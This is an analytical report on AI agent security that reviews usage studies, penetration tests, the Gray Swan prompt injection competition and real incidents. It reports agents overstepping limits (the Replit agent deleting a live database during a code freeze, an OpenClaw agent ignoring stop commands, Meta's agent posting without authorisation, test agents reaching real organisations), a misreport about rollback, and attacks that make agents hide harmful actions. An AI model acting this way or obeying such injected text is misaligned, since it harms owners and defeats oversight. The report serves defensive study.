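To estimate how many threats they had missed, Pandey and colleagues randomly selected 140 skills they had judged harmless and read every file. None was malicious, which suggests with 95% confidence that they missed a threat in at most 2.1% of such skills. They give no false-positive rate, so some skills they flagged may be harmless. The 2.1% limit applies only to the judgement of malice, not to the list of abilities.

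### How people supervise their agents

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its models, both in Claude Code and through other software. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings.

Experienced users gave the agent more freedom but also stopped it more often. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of the study, automatic approval rose from 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with 750 or more. The interruption rate rose from 5% to about 9%. Many experienced users seem to have stopped checking every step and started watching for signs of trouble.

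That is more reassuring than the automatic approvals alone, but interrupting works only if the user notices the problem in time. A programmer may spot a mistake while watching an agent write code, but the kitchen firm's office manager probably wouldn't be watching when her agent opened a hostile invoice. The figures also compare people with different amounts of experience, and those who reached 750 sessions may have been more comfortable with automation from the start.

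*Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026) reports that most of the agents' actions were low-risk, though some were in areas such as healthcare and finance. The study, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), suggests that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. In that respect, the usage data suggest a smaller problem than the October survey, in which 70% of firms said AI now took actions that had needed approval a year earlier.

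Manual approval may not provide much protection, however. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission requests and suggests that reviewing them can become a habit. The percentage alone doesn't establish whether users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would also have approved 97% if only 3% of the requests deserved refusal.

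### What developers disclose

The latest AI Agent Index is an academic review of what developers have published about 30 prominent agents. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 25 of the 30 had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had none from outside testers. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

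Developers may have run tests without publishing them, so the index cannot show how secure the agents are. But the office manager would have no published results for comparing most of the 30 agents, which is the situation Akerlof's used-car example describes.

The index found published security incidents or concerns for only five agents, and documented weaknesses to prompt injection for two. More agents almost certainly have this weakness, because prompt injection comes from the way language models process input. The low counts probably reflect limited disclosure more than the agents' safety.

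Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) describes an assessment that scored 100 commercial and publicly available agents on their exposure to attack, the damage they could do and their defences. The 11% pass rate depends on where the assessors set the passing standard. It also applies to the agents as products, and owners can make them safer or less safe through their own settings.

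### Measurements repeated over time

Most counts that have been repeated have risen. TrendAI found 492 MCP servers without authentication or encryption in July 2025 and 1,467 a few months later. The number of exposed servers roughly tripled, but if the total number of MCP servers also tripled, the share that was exposed stayed the same.

Censys counted 12,520 reachable MCP services on April 28, 2026 and more than 21,000 servers on May 6. It had started collecting the data only on April 24, so much of the increase may come from a new scanner finding servers that already existed.

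Bitsight's daily scans are the most consistent series for OpenClaw because they checked the same port each time. They found 177% more installations on January 28 than on January 27. In *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, SecurityScorecard notes that the number of exposed systems usually falls after a first scan, as owners install updates. The number of exposed OpenClaw systems rose because new users arrived faster than existing ones secured their installations.

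The trend after February is less clear. CyberDesserts says that exposure fell by about 53% by the end of March, but it compares SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000 with its own count from Censys. Some of the fall may be real, since owners had received many warnings by then, but we can't tell how much by comparing counts from two different scanners.

Padilla found that 41.6% of 464 exposed MCP servers were gone three days later, and takes this as a sign that developers deploy them without a security review. It could equally mean that people were shutting down short-lived tests, which would leave attackers less time to find them.

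*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compares three snapshots of ClawHub and finds that the number of visible skills nearly doubled in 91 days, after which monthly new listings fell from their spring peak. Claude Code's longest sessions grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, according to jc-aiwiki, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds.

The share of MCP servers without authentication can be compared only roughly over time. Goldberg's earlier study, *Exposing the Unseen*, found 1,862 MCP servers and checked 119, all of which listed their tools without authentication. Zhou and colleagues later found that 40.55% of servers lacked authentication. Some improvement between the two studies is plausible, because MCP originally had no authentication requirement and a revision in March 2025 added a standard method. But the studies found their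 servers in different ways, so the fall from 100% to 40.55% may reflect the choice of servers as much as better security.

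## What controlled tests of agents find

A scan can show that an agent has loose settings, but not what an attacker could do with them. In a controlled test, researchers attack the agent under conditions they choose and can repeat with other models or settings.

### Two commercial products

In 2025 Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research ran penetration tests (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) on two commercial agent products, and they published the results in May 2026. They saw the first product's code, which sped up the work, but they think a determined attacker could have learned much the same without seeing it.

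The first product helped programmers fix bugs on GitHub. When the owner of a repository tagged a bug report, the assistant read the report and its comments, searched the code and suggested a fix, which it could also write. The testers found that someone with no rights beyond filing a bug report could steer the suggested fix and run programs on the servers that hosted the assistant. From there they could reach storage holding copies of other repositories that used the product.

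The second product let customers build and publish their own chatbots. Two of its tools ran customers' code on the provider's servers but did not keep that code contained. The testers found security certificates and the addresses of internal services, and nothing limited which outside computers the code could contact. Files from earlier sessions also remained, so one customer might have seen another's data. The model identified one of the testers' requests as potentially unsafe but still carried it out.

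Afterwards, Eykholt and colleagues asked the developers what protection they had relied on. The GitHub assistant's team said that an owner who tagged a report was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But a bug report can contain text that GitHub does not display but the assistant reads, so an owner could tag a report without seeing the instructions in it.

The same team had also written a filter with lists of permitted and forbidden commands. The filter compared the text of each command with the lists but could not detect what the command would do. Some permitted programs could start other programs, and the filter did not check a command against the forbidden list if it matched the permitted one.

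The developers had also trusted the security of their existing cloud because it had already hosted ordinary applications. Its monitoring looked for suspicious activity from outside addresses, so it did not flag the agent's commands, which came from a trusted internal service.

These answers are better evidence about missing knowledge than most of the surveys, because the developers explained their reasoning. The team that trusted its cloud security did not understand how an agent differs from an ordinary application. The team that wrote the filter knew that commands were dangerous but not how to contain them. Treating a tag as consent partly reflects incentives, since it makes the owner responsible for actions she cannot foresee. Similarly, the second product had few restrictions because its developers expected customers to add safeguards before deploying their agents.

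Two products are too few to show how common such flaws are. To check whether agents had improved since, Eykholt and colleagues reviewed the February 2026 version of OpenClaw's code. They found several layers of protection, including lists of approved users, containers for running tools and a scan of skills. However, owners could set rules for the whole installation, one agent, one session or one tool, and some rules overrode others, so an owner could easily allow something they meant to forbid. An automatic audit might miss the mistake because it cannot check the rules against the owner's intentions.

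The sandbox was off by default, so an attacker who tricked the agent could in theory make it switch off its own protections. The review covered a different product, so it does not show whether the two commercial products improved.

### Four agents and sixteen attacks

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, argue that an agent's software should treat the model as an operating system treats an untrusted user. The software should enforce its rules even after someone has tricked the model. They tried 16 attacks on each of four agents:

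- OpenClaw
- IronClaw, a rewrite of the same idea that puts security first
- Nanobot, which keeps its code as short as possible
- NemoClaw, Nvidia's software for running OpenClaw inside a restricted container

The researchers mostly used the recommended default settings. They restored each machine to the same state before every test and monitored the operating system directly, so they did not have to rely on the agent's own account of its actions. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. For each agent, the table gives the number of successful attacks out of the number that applied.

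| What the attacker tries to do | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the agent run extra commands or new programs | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Read or change what belongs to another user or skill, or the agent's memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Reach protected files, settings or credentials | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Message outsiders or open any web address | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
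| Alter logs or evade the security audit | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| All attacks | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Two attacks worked on all four agents. One obtained information that another user had given the agent, and the other made the agent message someone who had not contacted it. If the kitchen firm's office manager let a fitter message her agent, he might be able to get it to repeat what she had told it about wages.

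Eleven of the 16 attacks came from someone who already had permission to message the agent, and the other five used a malicious skill. A user who never shares an agent is therefore safer than the table suggests, unless the same requests also work by email, which the researchers did not test. OpenClaw's default settings are designed for one trusted operator, so its result partly reflects a use they were not meant for.

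The researchers tested Nanobot with its sandbox turned on, as the project's instructions recommend. The sandbox is off by default, and Nanobot would probably have done worse without it.

Pirch and colleagues ran these tests with Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model, then repeated them on OpenClaw and IronClaw with other models. Switching to GPT-5.5 reduced the number of successful attacks from 16 to five on OpenClaw, but only from seven to six on IronClaw. The researchers conclude that the choice of model has a negligible effect on a substantial part of the attacks, which fits the IronClaw results much better than the OpenClaw results. However, a real attacker might have reworked the failed OpenClaw attacks for the new model, which the researchers did not do, so five is probably too low.

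### The Gray Swan competition

The security company Gray Swan tested the models more directly in the public red-teaming competition that OpenClaw's documentation cites, where outsiders attacked AI systems for prize money. The UK AI Security Institute, the US standards centre CAISI and several AI developers worked with Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 frontier models. About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, including at least one against every model.

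In each scenario, the agent had an ordinary task and the participant controlled one thing it would read, such as an email, a web page or a code comment. In one, a user asked which emails were urgent, and the participant had to use a marketing email to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent both took the harmful action and hid it in its final reply. After such an attack, the office manager would have received a normal-looking summary and her agent would have seemed to be working well, which supports the feedback argument.

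Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of attempts), though participants still broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%), which participants broke in all 37 scenarios. Among types of agent, those using tools such as email had the highest attack success rate (4.8%), followed by those that operated a screen (3.1%) and those that wrote code (2.5%).

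More capable models were not reliably more resistant to attack. The correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and how often attacks on it succeeded was weak (−0.31) and could easily have been due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues found that a model's family and training mattered more than its capability.

The competition made attacks easier in some ways than they would be in practice. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take, and the organisers asked for providers' protective filters to be turned off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to a single message.

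Attackers who can exchange several messages with an agent may do better. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers an earlier Gray Swan competition, describes a participant persuading an assistant over several turns to disclose another patient's medical records.

### One attempt and many

A low success rate per attempt may offer little protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

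1 − (1 − p)^n

At 0.5% per attempt, 200 attempts give 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 63% | 99% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

In two tests, repeated attacks succeeded less often than they would have if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test with very strong attacks, in which 4.7% succeeded at the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, 38% would have succeeded within ten and 99% within 100. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, the success rate rose from 17.8% for one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th, compared with almost 100% if the attempts had been independent.

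The formula's estimate is too high because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. If attacks work 5% of the time on one task in ten and never on the other nine, the average is still 0.5%, but 200 attempts would succeed on only about 10% of tasks, not 63%. The competition showed a similar pattern. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 324 per scenario. If all the scenarios had been equally difficult and received equal attention, participants should have broken it in about 80% of them, but they broke it in 35%.

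Differences between tasks can only lower the figure, but attackers who learn from their failures can raise it. They can also practise where the target won't see them. The GitHub assistant that IBM tested gave detailed replies even to failed attacks, so an attacker could practise on their own repository before trying someone else's. The kitchen firm might then receive only one hostile email, because the 199 failed attempts happened elsewhere.

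The competition suggests that attacks practised elsewhere would often work. Attacks that had beaten a Claude or GPT model worked at least half the time when Gray Swan repeated them on the same model. Gray Swan also took the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. Unlike the competition's participants, an attacker would still have to guess which tools and files the firm's agent had.

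### Whether newer models resist better

Newer models resist known attacks much better. Gray Swan repeated 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, and 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared with 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The choice of attacks may explain part of the difference, because participants wrote some of them against the older model and none against the newer one.

Most of the later figures come from system cards, in which developers publish test results when they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes results from a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 attacks that had worked on many models. Gray Swan ran the test itself.

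| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others had rates between 24% and 53%. In the scenarios most like the kitchen firm's, where the agent used tools such as email, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1.

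Scores like these go out of date as attackers find new methods. When Anthropic released Opus 5, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts on this benchmark, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. By September the rate for Opus 5 was 4.8%, but the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks by then, and some test conditions had changed.

Resistance to known attacks is a poor guide to resistance against an attacker who has prepared for a particular task. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each one. Without Anthropic's prompt injection detectors, 57% of its attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, and it broke 38 of the scenarios. Against Opus 5, 91% of attempts succeeded and it broke all 40. Anthropic considers this a stress test, because real attackers cannot usually train on the exact task they will attack.

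All the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in that test went through an older model, Opus 4.8. A filter meant to prevent misuse for hacking passes some requests to Opus 4.8, which answered about 64% of all requests in the test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This does not show that Fable 5.1 is immune, because the filter determined which requests it received, and those may have been easier to resist.

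The same filter helps explain why a newer model can do worse. An earlier version of the automated attacker succeeded in 9.3% of attempts on Fable 5.1 and 2.7% on Opus 5, which came out two months before Fable 5.1. An owner who upgraded for safety could therefore have become easier to attack in some coding tasks.

OpenAI publishes less data for comparison. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no rates. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted attacks well in chat but did worse when they came through tools and outside content, as they would for an agent that reads email. OpenAI acknowledged that it tested the earlier GPT-5.2 on attacks from the same data it used for training, so the results could not show whether the model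 would resist new attacks.

### Whether resistance keeps pace with access

Researchers fixed in advance what each agent in these tests could reach, so the results show how often attacks succeed but not how much damage agents could do as owners connect them to more systems. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 6.5 times lower for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5. An improvement of that size would offset up to a 6.5-fold rise in the damage a successful attack could do.

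Access has clearly grown in some places, including for Anthropic's own agents, but nobody has measured that growth in a unit comparable to a 6.5-fold fall in successful attacks. Agents that do more work also read more outside material, which gives attackers more opportunities. Newer models have probably made agents with fixed access safer, but agents whose access keeps expanding could have become either safer or more dangerous.

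### From test conditions to real use

None of these rates accounts for how often real attackers try, which also affects the risk. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, independent of the others, the kitchen firm's agent would have about a 1% chance of being successfully attacked in a year with ten hostile emails, and about a 63% chance in a year with a thousand.

Real deployments often have protections that researchers leave out or turn off, such as filters, approval steps and people who notice something odd. Anthropic notes that repeated attempts also make an attacker easier to detect, at least when the attempts reach the victim. But an owner may run an older model, add skills from strangers or leave a recommended sandbox off. Pirch and colleagues know how to configure an agent, so they could not show what settings the office manager would have ended up with.

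Testers are starting to include more of the software around agents. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public bug bounty from Gray Swan in which participants attack agents together with the software that runs them in commercial products. This should bring the measured rates of successful attacks closer to those for agents in use, although developers rather than ordinary owners presumably chose the settings.

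## What reported incidents show

The best-documented incidents involving AI agents have three causes. In some, an attacker used access granted to an AI tool. In others, an agent made a mistake with no attacker involved. The rest came from kinds of software flaws that existed long before agents. A more careful model could have prevented some of the mistakes, but it would not have stopped the misuse of a stolen token or the exposure of an unprotected database.

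### Attackers using an AI tool's access

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept records of their clients, sales and support requests. Each of these customers gave Drift tokens for its own Salesforce account, so anyone who stole Drift's tokens could enter the systems of many companies at once.

An attacker used Salesloft Drift to export large volumes of data from Salesforce instances from August 8 to at least August 18, 2025, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attacker then searched the data for passwords and keys to other services, and Google's researchers believe that finding these was the main purpose of the theft. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

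Larsen and colleagues do not explain how the theft was discovered. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on August 20, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. After the theft, Google advised customers to limit session length and search their records for stored passwords and keys. Long sessions and stored credentials were presumably weak points that customers could have fixed beforehand.

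Eight days later, Google confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to access a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The tokens worked only for accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift, so the attacker could not read anyone else's mail at the same companies. Limiting losses in this way is the purpose of the principle of least privilege, which calls for granting only the permissions needed.

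In a 2026 case, an attacker reached Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, through an AI tool the company had not chosen. A Vercel employee had signed up for the office tool, made by Context.ai, with a work account and granted it access. Vercel itself was not a customer, according to Context.ai's *Security Update*. Vercel reported that the attacker, who had compromised Context.ai, took over the employee's Google account, moved from there into Vercel's systems and read settings that belonged to customers' projects.

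Vercel classed these settings as non-sensitive, but the security company Trend Micro notes that they could include credentials. Vercel evidently did not effectively block employees from connecting unapproved tools to their work accounts, and it protected this class of settings less well than others.

Context.ai had detected and stopped an intrusion the month before. It hired a forensic firm, warned one customer and shut down the consumer product. The forensic investigation missed the part of the theft that mattered to Vercel. Context.ai did not learn that the attacker had probably also taken users' tokens until Vercel gave it more information.

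### Agents that made mistakes

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application by instructing an agent on the development platform Replit. The agent could change the live database, which held contact details for executives. Lemkin had built everything on Replit, which did not automatically separate live data from development data.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change, but the agent deleted the database anyway. The freeze was only an instruction to the model. Denying the agent permission to delete the database would have prevented this regardless of the model's output.

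The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback could not restore the data. According to Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, a rollback did cover database changes, and Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself. The public learned of the case because he posted about it on X. Replit then automatically separated development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

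According to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Lemkin had worked with the agent for nine days. The article concludes that vibe coders, who build software by describing it to an AI, may overestimate or misunderstand what agents can do. Lemkin seems to have overestimated how reliably the agent would obey him, but Replit's developers were better placed to prevent the deletion.

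In December 2025, Amazon engineers were using Kiro, the company's own coding agent, on a service that shows cloud customers what they are spending. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report, based on accounts from unnamed employees, that Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment. The service was down for 13 hours in parts of mainland China. Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change, but it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected.

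Amazon blames the outage on a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), not on AI. It says the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions, that no customer asked about it, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

In both accounts, the permissions were too broad. The accounts differ on whether the agent's decision to delete a working environment was also a cause. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but it gives no evidence about how often a person would have. Whether an agent needs tighter permissions than the engineer who runs it depends on that frequency.

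In March 2026, an AI agent at Meta caused a data exposure without accessing the affected systems itself. An engineer had asked the internal agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that the agent posted an answer there without authorisation, and another employee followed its advice. For nearly two hours, employees could access systems containing company and user data that they had no right to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating but said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

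There was no check before the agent posted or before the employee's change took effect. The post was labeled as AI-written, but the employee relied on it anyway. An agent's effective access can therefore include the permissions of people who act on its advice, as well as those of other agents. The Decoder does not report how Meta discovered the exposure or what Meta changed afterwards.

### Ordinary flaws in software

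Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and exchange messages. Its founder said publicly that he had written none of its code and that AI had built it from his plan. The site held a key for each registered agent, and anyone with that key could post and send messages as the agent. Some agents had also sent each other keys to OpenAI's services in private messages.

Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, were browsing Moltbook like ordinary users when they found, within minutes, that anyone could read and change its whole database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* traces this to a single missing database setting, which should have restricted who could see which records. The database contained 1.5 million agent keys, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations.

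About 17,000 people owned all 1.5 million agents, so the number of keys overstates the exposure. Wiz reports that the data was exposed but does not report that anyone stole it. Another researcher found the same flaw independently, so others may have found it too.

Wiz contacted the site on the evening of January 31, 2026, and the site made the last of several fixes a little over three hours later. The first fix protected the most sensitive records, but strangers could still edit posts, which Wiz confirmed by changing one. Thousands of agents read those posts, so an attacker could have planted instructions in them. An ordinary database mistake could therefore have exposed agents to prompt injection through no fault of their owners.

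Flaws in business software also let outsiders into Anthropic's systems in October 2026. Cathedral, a security start-up only a few months old, used its own AI agents to look for weaknesses under a programme that lets researchers test Anthropic's systems. The agents got in through third-party software in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) specifies that this was sales, HR and IT software. Cathedral did not get in through Anthropic's own agents or its Claude model.

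Anthropic's use of these products had given them access to its business data. Cathedral's agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages about advanced models. Neither side has named the vendors or the flaws, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this access Anthropic could have prevented by limiting what each product could reach.

The two companies agree that Cathedral got in but disagree about how much it matters:

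| | Cathedral's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Significance | Ordinary business software can endanger the most advanced organisations, and US companies should take this as a warning | Cathedral overstated what the findings mean for national security |
| Extent | The researchers kept their access to data to an absolute minimum | They reached a limited set of systems, with some customer contact details but no customer conversations, source code or model weights |
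| Conduct | The researchers followed best practice for security research | They did not fully follow the programme's rules or disclose everything they had done |

*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic also says that Cathedral first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the 12 hours may cover only the successful attempt.

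A Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting, 凤凰网科技's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), adds that Anthropic disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed a fix. It also reports that Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read Cathedral's draft at the newspaper's request. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem that many companies struggle with, and that Anthropic could have managed its vendors better. His view deserves more weight than Cathedral's or Anthropic's, since Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic has a reputation to protect.

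### Whether expertise would have been enough

Few of these losses clearly happened because the owner did not know how to prevent them.

| Case | What was missing | Who could have supplied it | Did they lack the expertise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Shorter sessions, and records free of passwords | Salesloft and its customers | Some customers may have |
| Vercel | A block on unapproved tools, and better protection for customers' settings | Vercel | Probably not |
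| Replit | Separate databases for development and live use | Replit | No, though Lemkin may have |
| Amazon | A narrower role, and a second person's approval | Amazon | No |
| Meta | Approval before posting, and a check on the change | Meta | No |
| Moltbook | One database setting | The founder | Probably |
| Anthropic | Sounder vendor software, and tighter limits on its access | Anthropic and its vendors | Probably not |

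Moltbook is the clearest example of the gap. Its founder launched a popular site without writing code, and someone who knew databases could have protected it by turning on a standard feature. Wiz similarly concludes that software has become much easier to build but that securing it has not kept pace. It suggests that AI assistants should turn on such settings by default, which would have protected Moltbook even if its founder knew nothing about databases.

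Amazon, Meta and Anthropic all employ people who understand permissions well. Their cases suggest that expertise within a company doesn't help unless it leads to controls that work even when an employee is rushed or mistaken. Amazon already required two people to approve Kiro's changes, but a misconfigured role let the agent bypass that rule.

According to The Decoder, Summer Yue, the head of safety at Meta's AI division, wrote in February 2026 that her OpenClaw agent had deleted emails despite clear instructions not to, and had ignored her commands to stop. She presumably understood the risks of agents better than almost any other owner, but like Lemkin, she relied on the model to obey an instruction.

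These cases show that expertise is not enough to prevent incidents, but they are poor evidence of how much it helps. If an expert gives an agent a read-only token and an attack then fails, there is no incident to report. Journalists also take more interest in a mistake at Amazon than in the same mistake at a kitchen firm. A collection of famous incidents will therefore include many involving experts, even if experts have far fewer incidents than everyone else.

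### What incident databases add

Incident databases group reports of the same event, which helps most when the parties disagree. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*, on the Kiro outage, summarises both the reported deletion and Amazon's denial. Someone who found only the Financial Times story or only Amazon's reply would get a much more one-sided account.

However, collecting reports does not verify them. One article in the AI Incident Database describes a second outage at Amazon, involving another of the company's AI assistants. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected its cloud services is entirely false. Anyone who counts each article as an incident, or accepts every claim in them, might record two outages when there was only one.

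Automatic summaries can introduce further errors. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) is an AI-generated entry, with a notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views. It attributes the exposure partly to "Meta's OpenClaw", but OpenClaw does not belong to Meta. Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* describes the agent as an in-house tool similar to OpenClaw. The OECD entry may have confused this tool with Yue's agent.

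Even careful accounts change as investigations continue. In their August 26, 2025 report, Larsen and colleagues repeated Salesloft's statement that the Drift theft had not affected customers without a Salesforce connection. Two days later, Google advised all Drift customers to treat their tokens as potentially compromised. A database that kept only the first account would understate how many companies were at risk.

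These databases help researchers find cases and compare their causes. To judge whether better knowledge would have prevented a loss, they also need to know what permissions the agent had, who approved them and what that person understood. News reports rarely cover all three, so the databases that rely on them usually lack some of this information.

### Why the cases do not give a rate

Nobody knows how many agents were running without trouble while these incidents happened. The number of published incidents depends on four quantities:

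published incidents = agents in use × incidents per agent × share noticed × share published

Suppose the number of agents grows tenfold in a year while each agent becomes half as likely to cause an incident. If the other two quantities stay the same, the number of published incidents rises fivefold, although each agent has become safer. If journalists covered twice as large a share of incidents, the number of published incidents would double even if nothing else had changed.

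In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in what OpenAI called a "significant security incident", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 records of its own tests and found three cases in which its models had interacted with real organisations instead of simulated ones, according to UC Today's *OpenAI, Now Anthropic*. That is about one case per 47,000 records. Such a rate can rarely be calculated for reported incidents, because the total is usually unknown.

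This rate does not apply to ordinary agents, because the models were taking cybersecurity tests and most owners don't ask their agents to attack anything. But two of the three organisations reportedly did not know about the intrusions until Anthropic told them. Three cases are too few to estimate how many incidents go unnoticed, though they show that a list based on victims' reports can miss real intrusions, even when the company responsible can find them in its own records.

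The kitchen firm would be even less likely to appear in such a list. If its agent leaked the customer list, the office manager might never find out. If she did, she would have little reason to tell a journalist, who might not be interested anyway. The published cases therefore overrepresent well-known companies, dramatic mistakes and flaws found by security companies that want publicity.

Reported incidents may also underrepresent prompt injection. Many controlled tests focus on it, but it played no reported part in the seven cases above. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* mentions EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let an email expose sensitive data without the user clicking anything. The flaw was patched, and it is not a documented case of theft.

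Attackers may rarely use prompt injection because stealing a token is easier, or they may use it more often than victims notice, as the concealed attacks in the Gray Swan competition suggest. The harm from malicious skills in OpenClaw's marketplace is also unclear, because researchers' counts of the skills do not show how many people installed them or what those people lost.

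## Technical measures and the evidence that they work

Some measures make an agent's model harder to trick, while others limit what the agent can do even after an attacker has tricked the model. Limits on access work against attacks nobody has thought of yet, but they can also stop an agent from doing what its owner wants, so a fair test counts completed tasks as well as blocked attacks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes also counting wrong refusals, delays and the effort a measure demands from users. Because researchers have not agreed on such criteria, as the paper notes, comparisons between measures are rough.

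### Narrow permissions and short-lived credentials

Suppose the kitchen firm's office manager asks her agent every morning to summarise that day's meetings. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* divides least privilege into five levels, and the table shows how each applies to her request.

| Level | Full access | Least privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent can see | Everything for mail, calendar, files and payments | One tool that reads calendar events |
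| When it can use them | At any time | Only while it prepares the summary |
| What it can ask for | Any calendar, any date | Her calendar, today |
| What data it gets back | Whole entries, with notes and guests' addresses | Times, titles and places |
| What it can pass to other agents | All its permissions | Nothing |

Suppose a supplier's meeting invitation contains hidden instructions for the agent to delete next week's fittings and email the customer list to a stranger. An agent with full access could do both. With least privilege, the calendar service would reject the deletion, and the agent would have neither the list nor a way to send it. Text hidden in the invitation's notes would not reach the model, but text in the title would, and it could still make the agent leave a meeting out of the summary.

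The office manager could not get all of this from her calendar's settings. Google Calendar's read-only permission for events covers every date, and the narrower permission that shows only her busy times would hide the titles. A program between the agent and the calendar would have to select today's events and remove the notes.

Short-lived credentials add a time limit. *CreepScope* (2026) defines two measures of excess access. The first is the set of permissions the agent can use at a given step but doesn't need for it. The second also leaves out permissions that later steps will need. While the agent reads the calendar, its permission to message the office manager is excess under the first measure but not the second, because it will need that permission a moment later. Once it has read the calendar, no remaining step needs calendar access, so that token could expire.

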